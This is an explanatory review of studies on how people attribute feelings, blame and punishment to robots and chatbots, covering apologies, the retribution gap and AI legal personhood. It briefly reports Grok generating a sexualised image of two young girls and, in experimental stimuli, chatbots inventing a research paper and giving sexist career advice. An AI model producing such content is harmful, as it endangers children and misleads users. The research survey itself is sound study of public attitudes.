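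Those participants also agreed more strongly, for example, that HK-12 should be protected from harm, and were more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked. In a mediation analysis, the increase in perceived pleasure accounted for both changes. How the robot was treated did not affect people's reluctance to hit it with a bat, which was high in every version. With only about 32 readers per version and several outcomes, the results are suggestive at best. People may also value something more after imagining the trouble of repairing it, and then credit it with feelings because they value it.

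Tanibe and colleagues suggest that people who help know their own good intentions, which makes the moral side of the act vivid to them. Bystanders in Ward's experiments did not need this knowledge, perhaps because harmful events have more impact than helpful ones and lead people to look for someone's intention behind the harm.

The finding also affects how to read the replications, because they compared cruelty with care and had no neutral version. In the kind version of George's story, Dr Richardson actively looks after him. If care also makes a robot seem more able to feel, the replications understate the effect of cruelty. Wieringa and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their participants were bystanders and the bystanders in Tanibe's research showed no effect. The researchers still recommend that future experiments include a neutral version.

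### When the effect appears

Three conditions seem to make the harm-made mind effect more likely, although the evidence for each is uneven. One is that the harm is intentional. Unintentional harm did not produce the effect in Ward's stories, and both versions of Dr Richardson stab George on purpose. The avatars are the exception, since a visible wound made them seem to have more mind whether or not the person in front of them meant harm. Intent probably matters most when people only hear about an incident, as when they read a news report about someone abusing a chatbot.

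People also have to think the act is wrong. In the 2020 avatar study, participants rated pointing a taser at the robot 3.63 on a scale where 4 is neither right nor wrong, compared with 2.29 for pointing it at the human avatar. The taser may have had no effect on the robot's perceived mind because participants barely objected to it. But thinking an act is wrong is clearly not enough to make people see a victim. Participants thought it was wrong to stab George whether or not he had emotions, and on average they did not think he could feel pain. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 video clips of violence and abuse against a human or a robot, and reported no significant difference in how moral people found the behaviour toward each.

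People can condemn the abuse of a robot because of what it reveals about the abuser. Wieringa's participants rated Dr Richardson as much less kind and helpful in general when he stabbed George than when he looked after him. The difference between the stories explained 36 per cent of the variation in these ratings in the first experiment and 22 per cent in the second, but only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of George's pain. The stabbing changed people's opinion of the man far more than their opinion of the robot. Someone who objects to a user tormenting a chatbot may be worried about the user, or about how the user will treat other people.

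The last condition is that the victim's mind is in doubt. Ward's participants saw more mind in a patient, a robot and a corpse after harm, and less in Sharon. Current AI systems seem to meet this condition, since most people rate them near the bottom of the scale for feeling but are not certain. The effect seems to be very small when people start out almost sure that a machine feels nothing, since the pain rating for George, the unemotional robot, rose only from 1.34 to 1.57 in the second experiment.

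All of these machines were innocent. George was stabbed out of envy or boredom, and HK-12 merely broke down. The effect depends on people thinking that someone has wronged the machine. If they blame a machine for deleting a company's data or injuring a patient, they may think it deserves whatever happens to it.

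## What feelings do people infer when an AI apologises or accepts blame?

People see much more feeling in a robot that says it feels guilty than in one that reports the same failure without emotion. The gap is at least three times the rise in George's pain rating after the stabbing. Unlike George and HK-12, which had done nothing wrong, this robot had let people die, so apologies are a good place to look for people who fault a machine and still think it can feel. However, nobody has shown that accepting blame alone makes a machine seem able to feel, because the robot that expressed guilt also acted sad.

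### A robot that let four miners die

In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), a humanoid robot called Nao told people about a decision it had made in a coal mine. A runaway train carrying four miners was heading for a wall, and the robot could flip a switch to send it onto a side rail, where it would kill one miner working there. The robot asked participants what they would do, then told them it had not flipped the switch. The researchers chose this ending because earlier work had found that people expect robots to save the greater number.

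Half of the participants heard the robot say flatly that one person had lived, four had died, and the outcome would have been different if it had flipped the switch. The others heard it say that it felt bad, regretted not saving the miners, and felt "guilty and ashamed". This version of the robot also looked down, and its eyes glowed blue to suggest sadness.

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment three times. In two online studies, 108 Americans and then 106 Dutch people watched the robot on video. In the third, 106 people in the Netherlands each sat alone with the robot while experimenters controlled it from another room. Participants rated how capable the robot seemed of things such as feeling joy, which counted towards experience, and remembering, which counted towards agency.

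| Average rating, 1–7 | Experience, flat robot | Experience, guilty robot | Agency, flat robot | Agency, guilty robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US participants, online | 2.72 | 4.06 | 3.95 | 5.08 |
| Dutch participants, online | 2.06 | 3.68 | 3.87 | 5.04 |
| Dutch participants, laboratory | 2.20 | 3.79 | 3.80 | 5.02 |

Going by the published averages and spreads, expressing guilt raised a robot's perceived experience by about 0.9 standard deviations in the American study, 1.5 in the Dutch online study and 1.3 in the in-person laboratory study. These effects are very large for this field. But the guilty robot's average rating stayed close to 4, the middle of the scale, so listeners as a group were undecided about whether it could feel. They clearly doubted that the flat robot could.

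Agency rose as well, by between 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues suggest that people assume an emotional robot is also "smarter". The general-mind account predicts that the two ratings will rise together. In the laboratory, the sum of the agency and experience ratings rose from 6.00 to 8.81, while the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.23. Typecasting implies that a robot confessing to a wrong should gain agency at the expense of feeling, which did not happen. A defender of typecasting could reply that participants hardly saw the robot as a culprit, since the online groups rated its blame for the deaths at only 3.13 and 2.59 out of 7.

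### Guilt, fault and a lowered head

Lee and colleagues describe the guilty robot's behaviour as apologetic, though it never said sorry. Unlike the flat robot, it named feelings, expressed regret about its own choice and looked sad, and any of these differences could have raised the ratings. People are likely to say that a robot appears able to feel if it says it feels bad, and some participants may only have been describing its performance, as they might say that an actor appeared heartbroken.

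Both robots also admitted that they had left the switch alone, so the comparison cannot show whether the admission itself made the robot seem more able to feel. To test that, Lee and colleagues would have needed a robot that blamed a jammed switch, or one that told the story without revealing what it did.

It is also unclear how much fault the robot had to admit. Only 35 per cent of the American participants and 25 per cent of the Dutch online participants said they would have flipped the switch. So most online participants who saw the guilty robot probably heard it express shame about a choice they would have made themselves, and may have taken this as sensitivity, not as an admission of guilt. In the laboratory, however, 71 of the 106 participants would have flipped the switch, and the guilty robot's lead in perceived experience was about the same as online, so agreeing with the robot's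 choice probably made little difference to how much feeling people saw in it.

A better experiment would vary accepting fault and expressing emotion separately. One robot would say "It was my fault, and I should have flipped the switch" in a neutral voice. Another would say it was heartbroken about the miners without mentioning fault. A third would do both, and a fourth would do neither. If people thought the robot that only accepted fault was more able to feel than the robot that did neither, then accepting blame is enough to make people infer feeling. On the present evidence, it is quite possible that the whole effect comes from the emotional words and the lowered head.

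Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, came close to this design. In their study of 37 people, an AI voice assistant varied in how sincerely it apologised for its errors and in whether it took the blame or placed it elsewhere. Participants rated assistants that sincerely took the blame as more intelligent and more likeable, but neither rating measures what feelings people inferred.

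### Did the guilt change anything else?

The effects on blame and punishment are unsettled, and the paper's title makes them sound clearer than they are. The title refers to the online studies, where participants' views of the robot's mind helped to predict how much punishment they thought it deserved, but did not reliably predict how much they blamed it. In the laboratory, these views predicted neither. Participants did not give the robot more punishment than blame. For the miners' deaths, the Americans' ratings were 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment, and the Dutch online group's were 2.59 and 2.18.

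When Lee and colleagues took into account whether the American participants would have flipped the switch, those who saw more feeling in the robot wanted to punish it more, and those who saw more agency in it wanted to punish it less. Those who saw more feeling also blamed it slightly more, though that result only just reached significance (p = 0.049). These findings mostly conflict with Lee and colleagues' interpretation of the online results, which is that people may punish a robot because it seems not to feel.

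In the Dutch online study, perceived feeling was again associated with more punishment, but the association weakened as perceived agency rose. The published estimates imply that it would reverse only for participants who rated the robot's agency above about 5.5 out of 7, and even the robot that expressed guilt averaged 5.04. These are correlations among people who heard the same two stories. Lee and colleagues do not report average blame for each robot, so readers can't tell whether expressing guilt increased or reduced blame.

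In an online experiment about mistakes made by mixed teams of humans and AI, participants tended to assign more responsibility to the AI and less to the humans after the AI apologised. An apologetic machine might therefore seem more at fault as well as more able to feel.

Lee and colleagues measured moral standing only in the laboratory. The guilty robot scored 4.48 and the flat robot 3.99, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation that was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). With 53 people listening to each robot, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about one point. The study had just over a one in three chance of detecting a difference of the size it found.

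Based on the slopes that the survey by Ladak and colleagues found among AIs, the guilty robot's gains of 1.59 points in experience and 1.22 in agency should raise its moral standing by about 0.9 points, if the scales are comparable. The measured gain was 0.49, about half of that, but the margin of error includes both 0.9 and zero.

The pattern within the laboratory group fits the prediction less well. People who saw more agency in the robot gave it more moral standing (r = 0.29), but those who saw more feeling in it did not reliably do so. Participants felt closer to the guilty robot, rating how far they related to it at 2.83 against 2.17. Their compassion also rose more after they talked to it, by 0.89 points against 0.32. Lee and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test compared the whole spread of answers, and the gap between the two averages is small enough to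 be due to chance.

### Chatbots that say sorry

Language models apologise far more often than the robot Nao does, and usually for smaller things. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of chatbot apology on 162 participants. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry" and a correction. An explanatory apology also described how the mistake happened. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm the mistake might have done to the user.

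Participants read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who was interested in engineering. In another, it invented a research paper, and in the last, it gave the wrong time for a restaurant booking. For each mistake, participants chose between pairs of apologies. Overall, they preferred the explanatory apology, but they preferred the empathic one after the sexist career advice and had no clear preference after the invented paper.

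When explaining their choice, about a quarter of the people who chose an empathic apology praised its sincere and warm style, and 9 per cent mentioned human-like qualities. Of those who chose an explanatory apology, 16 per cent also said it showed human-like empathy, although it contained little more than "I'm sorry" and a sentence about time zones or training data. Some people may therefore infer feeling from a machine that merely explains its mistake, but these participants may equally have meant that the message was polite. Among people who rejected the empathic apology, 2 per cent objected to simulated or false emotions and 3 per cent found it uncannily human-like.

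Preferring an empathic apology did not mean believing that the chatbot felt empathy. Participants who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, and each additional point of perceived agency lowered the odds by about 13 per cent. The agency questions included whether chatbots can understand how others feel. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who see little mind in a chatbot value its empathy more because it makes the exchange feel more considerate. People who enjoyed chatting casually with chatbots were also more likely to choose the empathic apology, but believing that chatbots have minds, consciousness or emotions is not listed among the significant predictors.

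Few participants thought chatbots had minds when asked directly. They averaged 2.39 out of 7 on questions about whether chatbots have things like free will, consciousness and emotions, and about two thirds of their written comments stressed that chatbots lack human qualities. These answers were about chatbots in general, not the one that had just apologised to Alice, so they cannot show what effect any apology had.

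*How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* (Lim, Hong and Schneider, 2025) reports a study in which 464 participants judged apologies for corporate crises, written in a warm or competent tone and attributed to either an AI or a human. Participants found the human's apologies more sincere and reacted to the AI's with more negative emotion, though a warm tone reduced the AI's disadvantage. The results suggest that people discount remorse when they know a machine wrote it. But the AI was apologising for a company and had done nothing wrong itself, and a reader can doubt its sincerity without considering whether it feels anything.

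Most other research asks whether apologies keep customers and co-workers happy. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the field, lists 12 studies that measured how competent or able the machine seemed and five that measured how intelligent it seemed. The newest experiments continue this way:

- In 2026, TU Dortmund, a German university, reported an experiment in which 261 people used a conversational AI that failed. Human-like repairs and technical explanations restored trust about equally, but more people kept using the AI after an explanation.
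- *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested a delivery robot whose apologies responded to the emotions on the user's face. Participants reported their own emotions and rated their general impressions of the robot, their trust in it and how well they worked together.
- *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (2026) sets out a planned experiment in which a robot jokes while apologising for a box-sorting error. Its measures include trust, humour and willingness to use the robot again.

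UCF's *The New Frontline* describes a University of Central Florida experiment in which 311 people read about Pepbot, a restaurant robot that brought the wrong meal. The researchers measured how comfortable customers felt, not what feelings they saw in Pepbot. According to UCF's *when robots say sorry*, customers responded well when a robot offered a discount or voucher, but empathy worked better from a human.

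No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how much feeling people see in an AI when it apologises and when it does not. The 2021 robot experiment is still the closest test, although many people now receive apologies from chatbots every day.

### Apologies work better on people who already see feeling

Two studies tested the opposite direction, whether the feeling people already see in a machine affects how they respond to its apology. In a 2023 online experiment, 400 US participants rated how able a virtual warehouse robot was to feel and to act intentionally, then checked boxes that it picked for them. In four groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten. Depending on the group, it then apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), denied the mistake, promised to do better or said nothing. In a fifth group, it made no mistakes.

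The apology protected trust better among people who had seen more feeling in the robot beforehand. Perceived agency made no reliable difference. The researchers think a robot that seems to have feelings also seems more sincere. That explanation is plausible for the apology, but denials also worked better on the same people, and a denial expresses no remorse. Perhaps those participants were more willing to believe whatever the robot told them. The researchers also replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, so the final sample may have been more careful than most users.

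André and Pagani (2023), in *How should robots apologize to restore satisfaction after a service failure?*, had customers talk to a real chatbot. Its apology made them more satisfied only when they saw it as both highly able to feel and low in agency. An apology may look genuine when the chatbot seems sensitive but not very calculating, and like a tactic when it seems good at planning. That would be a kind of typecasting, though the warehouse experiment found no such role for agency.

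Both studies treat perceived feeling as a reason an apology succeeds, not as a result of the apology. They leave open whether a sceptic would begin to see feeling in the machine after enough apologies. If apologies mainly persuade people who already believe the machine can feel, they could widen the gap between believers and sceptics without adding believers.

### Whether a chatbot can apologise

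Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), three philosophers who worked on the comparison of rote, explanatory and empathic apologies, argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can produce only the rote kind, however heartfelt the wording. They begin with real examples. When one of the three told Microsoft's Copilot that its bad answer had cost them $130, it replied that it understood how frustrating this could be and wanted to help make things right. Google's Gemini assumed that a surgeon was a man and, when challenged, blamed "a subconscious bias on my part".

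Magnus and colleagues measure chatbots' apologies against an ideal that the philosopher Nick Smith calls the categorical apology. It has 12 typical features, including accepting responsibility, having the standing to accept it, regretting the act, committing to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt. A recorded apology for a delay on a telephone line has almost none of these features, and Magnus and colleagues think chatbots' apologies are no better.

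Their first reason is that apologising, like a judge passing sentence, is an act done with words, and it requires beliefs and intentions of one's own. They argue that chatbots have neither, and that repeating other people's use of "I" does not give them any. They acknowledge that some philosophers see something like beliefs in language models, but reply that even a machine that can make statements might not be able to apologise.

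The other reason is moral. An apology repairs a relationship only if whoever apologises can be held to account and can decide to change. Chatbots often apologise whenever a user complains, justifiably or not, and many forget the conversation when it ends. The point about memory applies less to systems that remember past conversations, as some already did when Magnus and colleagues wrote. They reply that if a chatbot happens to do better next time, that does not by itself amount to a change of heart.

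If Magnus and colleagues are right, a chatbot's apology expresses no remorse, but listeners may still hear remorse in it. A forged letter of apology can likewise convince its reader that the supposed sender is sorry. Magnus and colleagues accept this. They say that many users probably do not experience chatbot apologies as empty, and that someone who would call them empty on reflection may still respond to them differently in the middle of a conversation. Ashktorab and colleagues recorded low scores for chatbots' minds, but people gave those answers on reflection, so the scores may miss what users feel at the moment of the apology.

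An argument by Magnus and colleagues gives a reason to expect apologies to affect how people see a chatbot's mind. Some philosophers suggest that when a chatbot gives information, users pretend that it is telling them something, much as a stargazer uses Orion's belt to find a patch of sky without believing in Orion. This pretence is useful because it directs attention to the world. Magnus and colleagues point out that pretending a chatbot is sorry has no such use, because the only thing left to imagine is the chatbot's own attitudes. They offer this as an objection to treating the output as an apology. But if they are right, users who play along with an apology have to imagine a mind behind it, rather than think about the world as they can when a chatbot gives them a train timetable.

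People sometimes refuse to treat an AI's apology as real. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, generated a sexualised image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that Grok wrote "I deeply regret an incident" in response to a user's request, and that xAI itself had said nothing for days. Reuters, CNBC and others ran headlines saying that Grok had apologised, and Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objected that it had only generated the text someone asked for.

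According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors*, many users who replied to the statement rejected its regret, arguing that an AI cannot truly feel regret or face consequences. One called Grok "a non-sentient piece of code". They blamed its developers instead. Online replies come from people angry enough to write them, so they are weak evidence of how common this view is. A participant in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues similarly wrote that AI should not be held responsible "until it is proven sentient". People who think this way will blame a machine only if they already believe it can feel, so an admission of fault is unlikely to persuade them that it does.

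## Why do people want to punish AI and still refuse it legal personhood?

Many people would punish a machine that does serious harm, yet on average they think it cannot suffer and should not have the legal standing that would make punishment possible. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) found this in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, a survey experiment with 3,315 US participants. (Gabriel Lima also led the studies of bail decisions and AI-generated art.)

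A 2017 proposal by the European Parliament prompted the research. It suggested giving advanced robots a form of legal personhood, called "electronic personality", partly so that they could compensate for any damage they caused. An early draft mentioned rights as well as obligations, but the Parliament dropped the rights after experts and companies objected. The idea has since lost support. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* reports that later European documents warn against treating AI as human, and that a 2021 survey of US court decisions found little support among judges for expanding legal personhood.

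### Punishing a machine that cannot suffer

Lima and colleagues adapted four real court cases involving humans. In the medical cases, a doctor gives a patient a fatal dose of a drug, or sends home a patient who then suffers permanent brain damage. In the military cases, a soldier shoots an unarmed couple at point-blank range, or kills 16 unarmed women and children and reports them as enemy fighters. Each participant read one case, in which the offender was a human, a robot or (in the medical cases only) an AI program. The offender was described as either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Participants then rated how responsible the offender was, how much it should be punished and how aware it was of the consequences, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very").

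| Average rating, 0–3 | AI or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Based on the published averages and spreads, participants rated humans higher than machines by about 0.8 standard deviations for responsibility, 0.9 for punishment and 1.5 for awareness. They therefore wanted machines punished a good deal more than the machines' low awareness ratings would suggest. They also wanted about a quarter of a point more punishment for autonomous offenders than for supervised ones, whether human or machine. A replication with a demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

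Participants who were about to judge a machine first rated their agreement with statements about machines, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The researchers included a statement about assets because a machine that owns nothing cannot pay compensation under civil law. They included one about physical independence because they think criminal punishment needs a separate body from which something can be taken away. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates of the answers of people who wanted no punishment for the machine and of people who wanted the most, calculated from the published figures by assuming a straight-line relation.

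| Statement about the AI or robot | Average | Correlation with punishing it | Estimate, no punishment | Estimate, most punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should be allowed to hold assets | −0.96 | 0.11 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Should have physical independence, so that it can be punished | −0.55 | 0.21 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Can suffer as retribution | −0.89 | 0.28 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Is susceptible to punishment | −0.75 | 0.34 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
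| Can learn from its mistakes | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The averages could hide two groups, one that wants to punish machines and another that finds the idea absurd. The standard deviation of the punishment answers was 1.28, above the 1.12 that an even spread over the four options would give, so answers must have clustered at the two ends of the scale. Lima and colleagues confirm that a substantial number of people wanted no punishment at all. But the estimates suggest that many individuals did want to punish machines while refusing them legal personhood. Even the people who wanted the most punishment leaned towards saying that the machine could not suffer and should not own anything.

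The researchers read the −0.89 as a belief that punishing a machine would not achieve retribution, but the survey question was narrower. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Explaining the Punishment Gap of AI and Robots* (2020), participants rated whether a machine "can suffer as retribution", which concerns whether they think it can feel. They were not asked whether dismantling the robot would do justice. For deterrence, they rated whether the machine was susceptible to punishment, not whether punishing it would discourage other machines or their makers.

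If we read the item as a measure of perceived feeling, people who thought machines could suffer wanted to punish them more. But the correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the wish to punish, so most of that variation must come from something else.

### The retribution gap

The legal philosopher John Danaher had predicted this sort of conflict. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), he used the term "retribution gap" for the mismatch that arises when a machine does harm and people want to see a wrongdoer punished, but no one deserves the punishment. Retribution means punishing people because they deserve it, in proportion to their fault, rather than to prevent future harm. In Danaher's view, people deserve it only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it.

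Danaher cites research suggesting that people readily see events as the work of an agent, that every known society punishes, and that people judge how much punishment is due mainly by how blameworthy the offender is. He argues that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want someone to answer for it. But a robot lacks the beliefs, intentions and moral understanding that would make it deserve punishment. Its makers may not deserve it either, because a machine that learns can behave in ways they neither intended nor foresaw. If a large team built the machine, each member's share of any remaining fault may be tiny.

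Compensation cannot close this gap. A government can compensate injured people by making companies pay for harm without proof of fault, or by setting up an insurance fund, but neither measure identifies a culprit.

Danaher considers whether people will simply punish the robot. In the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, a hotel owner beats his broken-down car with a branch, and people might treat robots the same way. Danaher replies that this would satisfy the desire to punish by a trick. Worse, companies could escape blame they deserve by designing robots that attract it, for instance by making them look more human. He also considers holding senior managers responsible for their robots, much as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. This could work, but it might punish people unfairly. After the Second World War, an American military court sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki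 Yamashita to death for crimes that his troops committed, allegedly without his knowledge.

Danaher expects three consequences if the gap opens: people may blame scapegoats, they may lose trust in a legal system that punishes nobody, and opponents of retribution may find it easier to win support for other approaches.

The results of the 2021 survey support part of this argument. Participants wanted to punish machines and mostly agreed with Danaher that machines are poor targets. But they also had humans to punish, and they gave the machine's manufacturer, owner, programmer and supervisor each between 0.42 and 0.50 points more punishment than the machine. Danaher himself suspected that people would look to the humans behind a robot. His gap exists only if those humans do not deserve to be punished, which is a moral question that a survey cannot settle. The survey also could not show whether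 participants would have felt that something was missing once the humans had been punished.

Kneer and Christen tested the idea more directly in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2023), with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot, either an experienced human or an AI that makes its own decisions, instead bombs enemy soldiers who are surrendering.

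Participants held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, by 0.89 standard deviations, but the AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the seven-point scale overall, though not reliably in Japan. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.65 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human pair and the pair that included an AI. People seem to have assigned roughly the same total responsibility in both cases, but shifted some of it from the pilot to the general when the pilot was an AI. In the 2021 survey, respondents likewise assigned slightly more punishment to supervisors of machines than to supervisors of humans.

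Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's worry is realistic. But they asked people about responsibility, and someone can hold an AI pilot responsible without wanting to punish it. They also think Danaher overstates how much people punish for retribution, since some research suggests that people punish partly to encourage good behaviour in others.

### Where the fault goes when the AI cannot take it

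Jurors cannot legally assign fault to an AI. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors first divided fault among the injured person, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. After learning this rule, they divided the fault again among the first three.

Three jurors began with identical answers about an author whose confidential manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. They assigned 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. Their second answers were very different:

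| Juror | Author | Company | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| B | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Juror A moved all of the AI's fault to the company. Juror B divided it among the other three parties in almost the same proportions as before, so each share grew a little. Juror C more than doubled the author's share and reduced the company's, although the AI had been the only other party that could be seen as acting for the company. If the author had lost $100,000, a court that deducts the injured person's own share of the fault would award $90,000 on juror A's figures and $75,000 on juror C's.

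Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, the injured person ended up with some of its fault in 40 and the user did in 48, including 17 in which both did. The figures fall to 13 and 16 out of 95 if we count only increases beyond proportional growth like juror B's. The smaller numbers better show how often people actively shift fault to someone else, but the larger ones matter to the person whose compensation shrinks.

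No comparison group reconsidered the same case with the AI still on the list, so some people may have changed their minds simply because they thought about it again. The researchers had also written two of the four cases so that the company contributed nothing to the harm, which gave jurors a reason to blame something other than the company. However, about three quarters of the judgments that blamed the AI came from the other two cases.

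In his account of scapegoating, Danaher was mostly concerned that people would blame robots to spare companies, or blame companies unfairly. The results add another possibility, since some of the jurors made the injured person pay instead. Lawmakers are meanwhile assigning liability to companies. European rules that make producers liable for defective AI without proof of negligence cover products released from 9 December 2026, and Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault for certain discriminatory automated decisions between developers and deployers.

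### Why punish the machine as well?

Lima and colleagues suggest that people who want to punish a machine may really want to reform it. Reform was the only purpose of punishment that participants thought a machine could serve, and fixing a faulty robot makes sense. But if this were the main reason, the people who believed most strongly that machines can learn from their mistakes should have wanted more punishment. They did not (r = −0.02), although opinions about whether machines can learn varied widely enough for a relation to show up. The question may have been a poor test, because someone who thinks a machine will learn by itself may see no need to punish it, while someone who thinks it won't may want an engineer to reprogram it. Still, on the available evidence, reform probably doesn't explain most of the desire to punish.

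People might also punish a machine to send a message to others. By dismantling a robot that killed civilians, they could declare the killing wrong without hurting anyone. Lima and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. It fits Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that blame can be a way to teach. However, punishing the manufacturer would presumably send a clearer message, and participants did prefer that. An experiment could test the idea by telling some participants that nobody outside the company will hear of the punishment. If they want to punish the machine as much as other participants do, they are probably not trying to send a message.

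Anger is a simpler explanation. Participants read about dead patients and murdered children, and a furious person may want to hit back at whatever did it, as the hotel owner did with his car, without first deciding whether it can feel. This would explain why people punish a machine they think cannot suffer. It does not explain why participants who thought machines were susceptible to punishment punished them more, since a person in a rage should not care about that. Probably some participants were angry and others were thinking about what would work. Nobody asked them how angry they were, and whether punishing a machine would satisfy them is a separate question.

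The mock jurors provide a little indirect support for the view that such judgments express an opinion about who did wrong, because learning the practical consequences hardly affected how most of them assigned fault. In the last part of their task, some jurors learned legal rules with a threshold at which a small change in fault makes a large difference to the compensation, such as a rule that an injured person who is at least half at fault gets nothing. They moved the fault across the threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments (4 per cent), compared with 3 of 131 (2 per cent) among jurors who learned rules without one.

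The questionnaire may have encouraged punishment. Lima and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, under the title "How Would You Punish These Offenders?" Three of the four answers gave the machine some punishment, and someone clicking at random would have averaged 1.5, close to the actual 1.42. Half of the participants finished the survey in under five minutes. The repeat with a representative sample does not remove these worries if it used the same questions.

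Random clicking cannot fully explain the punishment ratings, because participants rated machines only 0.54 for awareness on the same scale and assigned humans far more punishment than machines. The researchers had also excluded people who could not say who the offender was or what it had done. The wording probably inflated the amount of punishment, but it seems unlikely to have created the wish to punish. The word "punished" is a bigger problem, since participants could take it to mean anything from a software update to destruction.

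The contradiction may also be smaller than Lima and colleagues think. They treat assets and independence as preconditions for punishment because a court would need them, but ordinary people may not. Medieval townspeople hanged a pig without first giving it property, and a hospital can switch off a robot doctor without asking a judge. Someone can consistently want a robot destroyed and refuse to let it own property. Participants in the bail study are harder to defend this way, because they held AI as liable as humans to compensate the people it had harmed, and an AI that owns nothing cannot do that.

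### From punishment to legal status

If wanting to punish machines led people to grant them legal standing, the two attitudes should rise together, but they are only weakly related. The correlation between wanting to punish a machine and being willing to let it hold assets was 0.11, so differences in punishment accounted for about 1 per cent of the differences in opinion about assets. For physical independence the correlation was 0.21, or about 4 per cent. The 0.21 estimate comes from only 224 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.33.

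The wording may explain part of even this weak link. The question about independence asked whether a machine should have it "so that it is susceptible to punishment", so people who wanted to punish machines had a reason to agree that was unrelated to the machine's interests. The early version of the question about assets similarly proposed that a machine should hold them so that it could be fined. Lima and colleagues removed the mention of fines for most participants, who still disliked the idea of machines holding assets.

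The correlations also don't show what causes what. People who see machines as more like persons may be readier both to punish them and to let them own things. Alternatively, Lima and colleagues suggest that if governments gave AI systems property or a legal status, punishing them might start to look feasible, and more people might want to do it. They recommend testing this with experiments that change how feasible punishment seems.

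The data rule out a strong link between wanting to punish machines and supporting letting them hold assets. On a five-point scale, someone who wanted the maximum punishment would be expected to rate the idea only about 0.3 points higher than someone who wanted none, and both would still oppose it.

A more recent survey found the same combination of attitudes even when people imagined a machine that could feel. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked 340 US adults to suppose they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, including feelings such as pleasure and pain. In that case, 77 per cent agreed that it should be held accountable for its actions, including 58 per cent who agreed strongly. Only 33 per cent agreed that it should have the autonomy to act freely outside the control of others, and 51 per cent disagreed. Support for civil and political rights was about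 as low. Among AI researchers, 74 per cent supported accountability and 29 per cent supported autonomy.

"Held accountable" is vaguer than "punished" or "legally liable", and some respondents may have meant only that somebody should investigate when the AI does harm. Still, most respondents in 2024 refused machines independence even though they had been told to assume that machines can feel. This undermines an obvious explanation of the 2021 findings, that people refuse because they think machines feel nothing.

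Fear may be a better explanation. Lima and colleagues suggested in the 2020 version of their paper that people associate independent machines with science fiction in which robots escape human control. In the 2024 survey, 59 per cent of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and only 14 per cent disagreed. For someone who thinks this way, holding a machine accountable and denying it independence are both ways of keeping it under control.

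## Does punishment make a wrongdoer thought unfeeling look like a sufferer?

Punishment probably doesn't make a wrongdoer that people think can't feel look much like a sufferer when they consider it fair, although a robot that pleads or trembles can get some pity even from the person punishing it. The harm-made mind experiments can't settle the question, because their robots were innocent. Readers who thought it was wrong to stab George, one of those robots, had a reason to see him as a victim that people don't have when they think a guilty robot deserves its punishment.

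An experiment could separate the two cases by keeping the damage the same and varying what the robot had done beforehand. A technician would always hit the robot's sensors with a hammer, but in some versions the robot would have chosen to injure a patient, and in others it would have done nothing wrong. Dyadic completion predicts that the damage would raise the pain rating mainly for the blameless robot. If the rating rose as much for the guilty one, visible damage would be enough to raise it, as it seemed to be with the burned avatars. No published experiment appears to make this comparison. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on the public's wish to punish AI and lists the effect of punishment on how human an AI seems among the open questions.

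### Less justice from punishing a machine

People tend to feel that justice has been done when a wrongdoer visibly suffers. So if punishing a machine made it look like a sufferer, people should find that about as satisfying as punishing a human.

Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (2026), found that punishing machines does not make them look like sufferers. In their pilot study, people saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them accordingly. In Study 1, people felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than a human. Studies 2 and 3 replicated some of these findings, and Eng and Yam cautiously conclude that punishing machines "does not consistently restore a sense of justice" the way punishing humans does.

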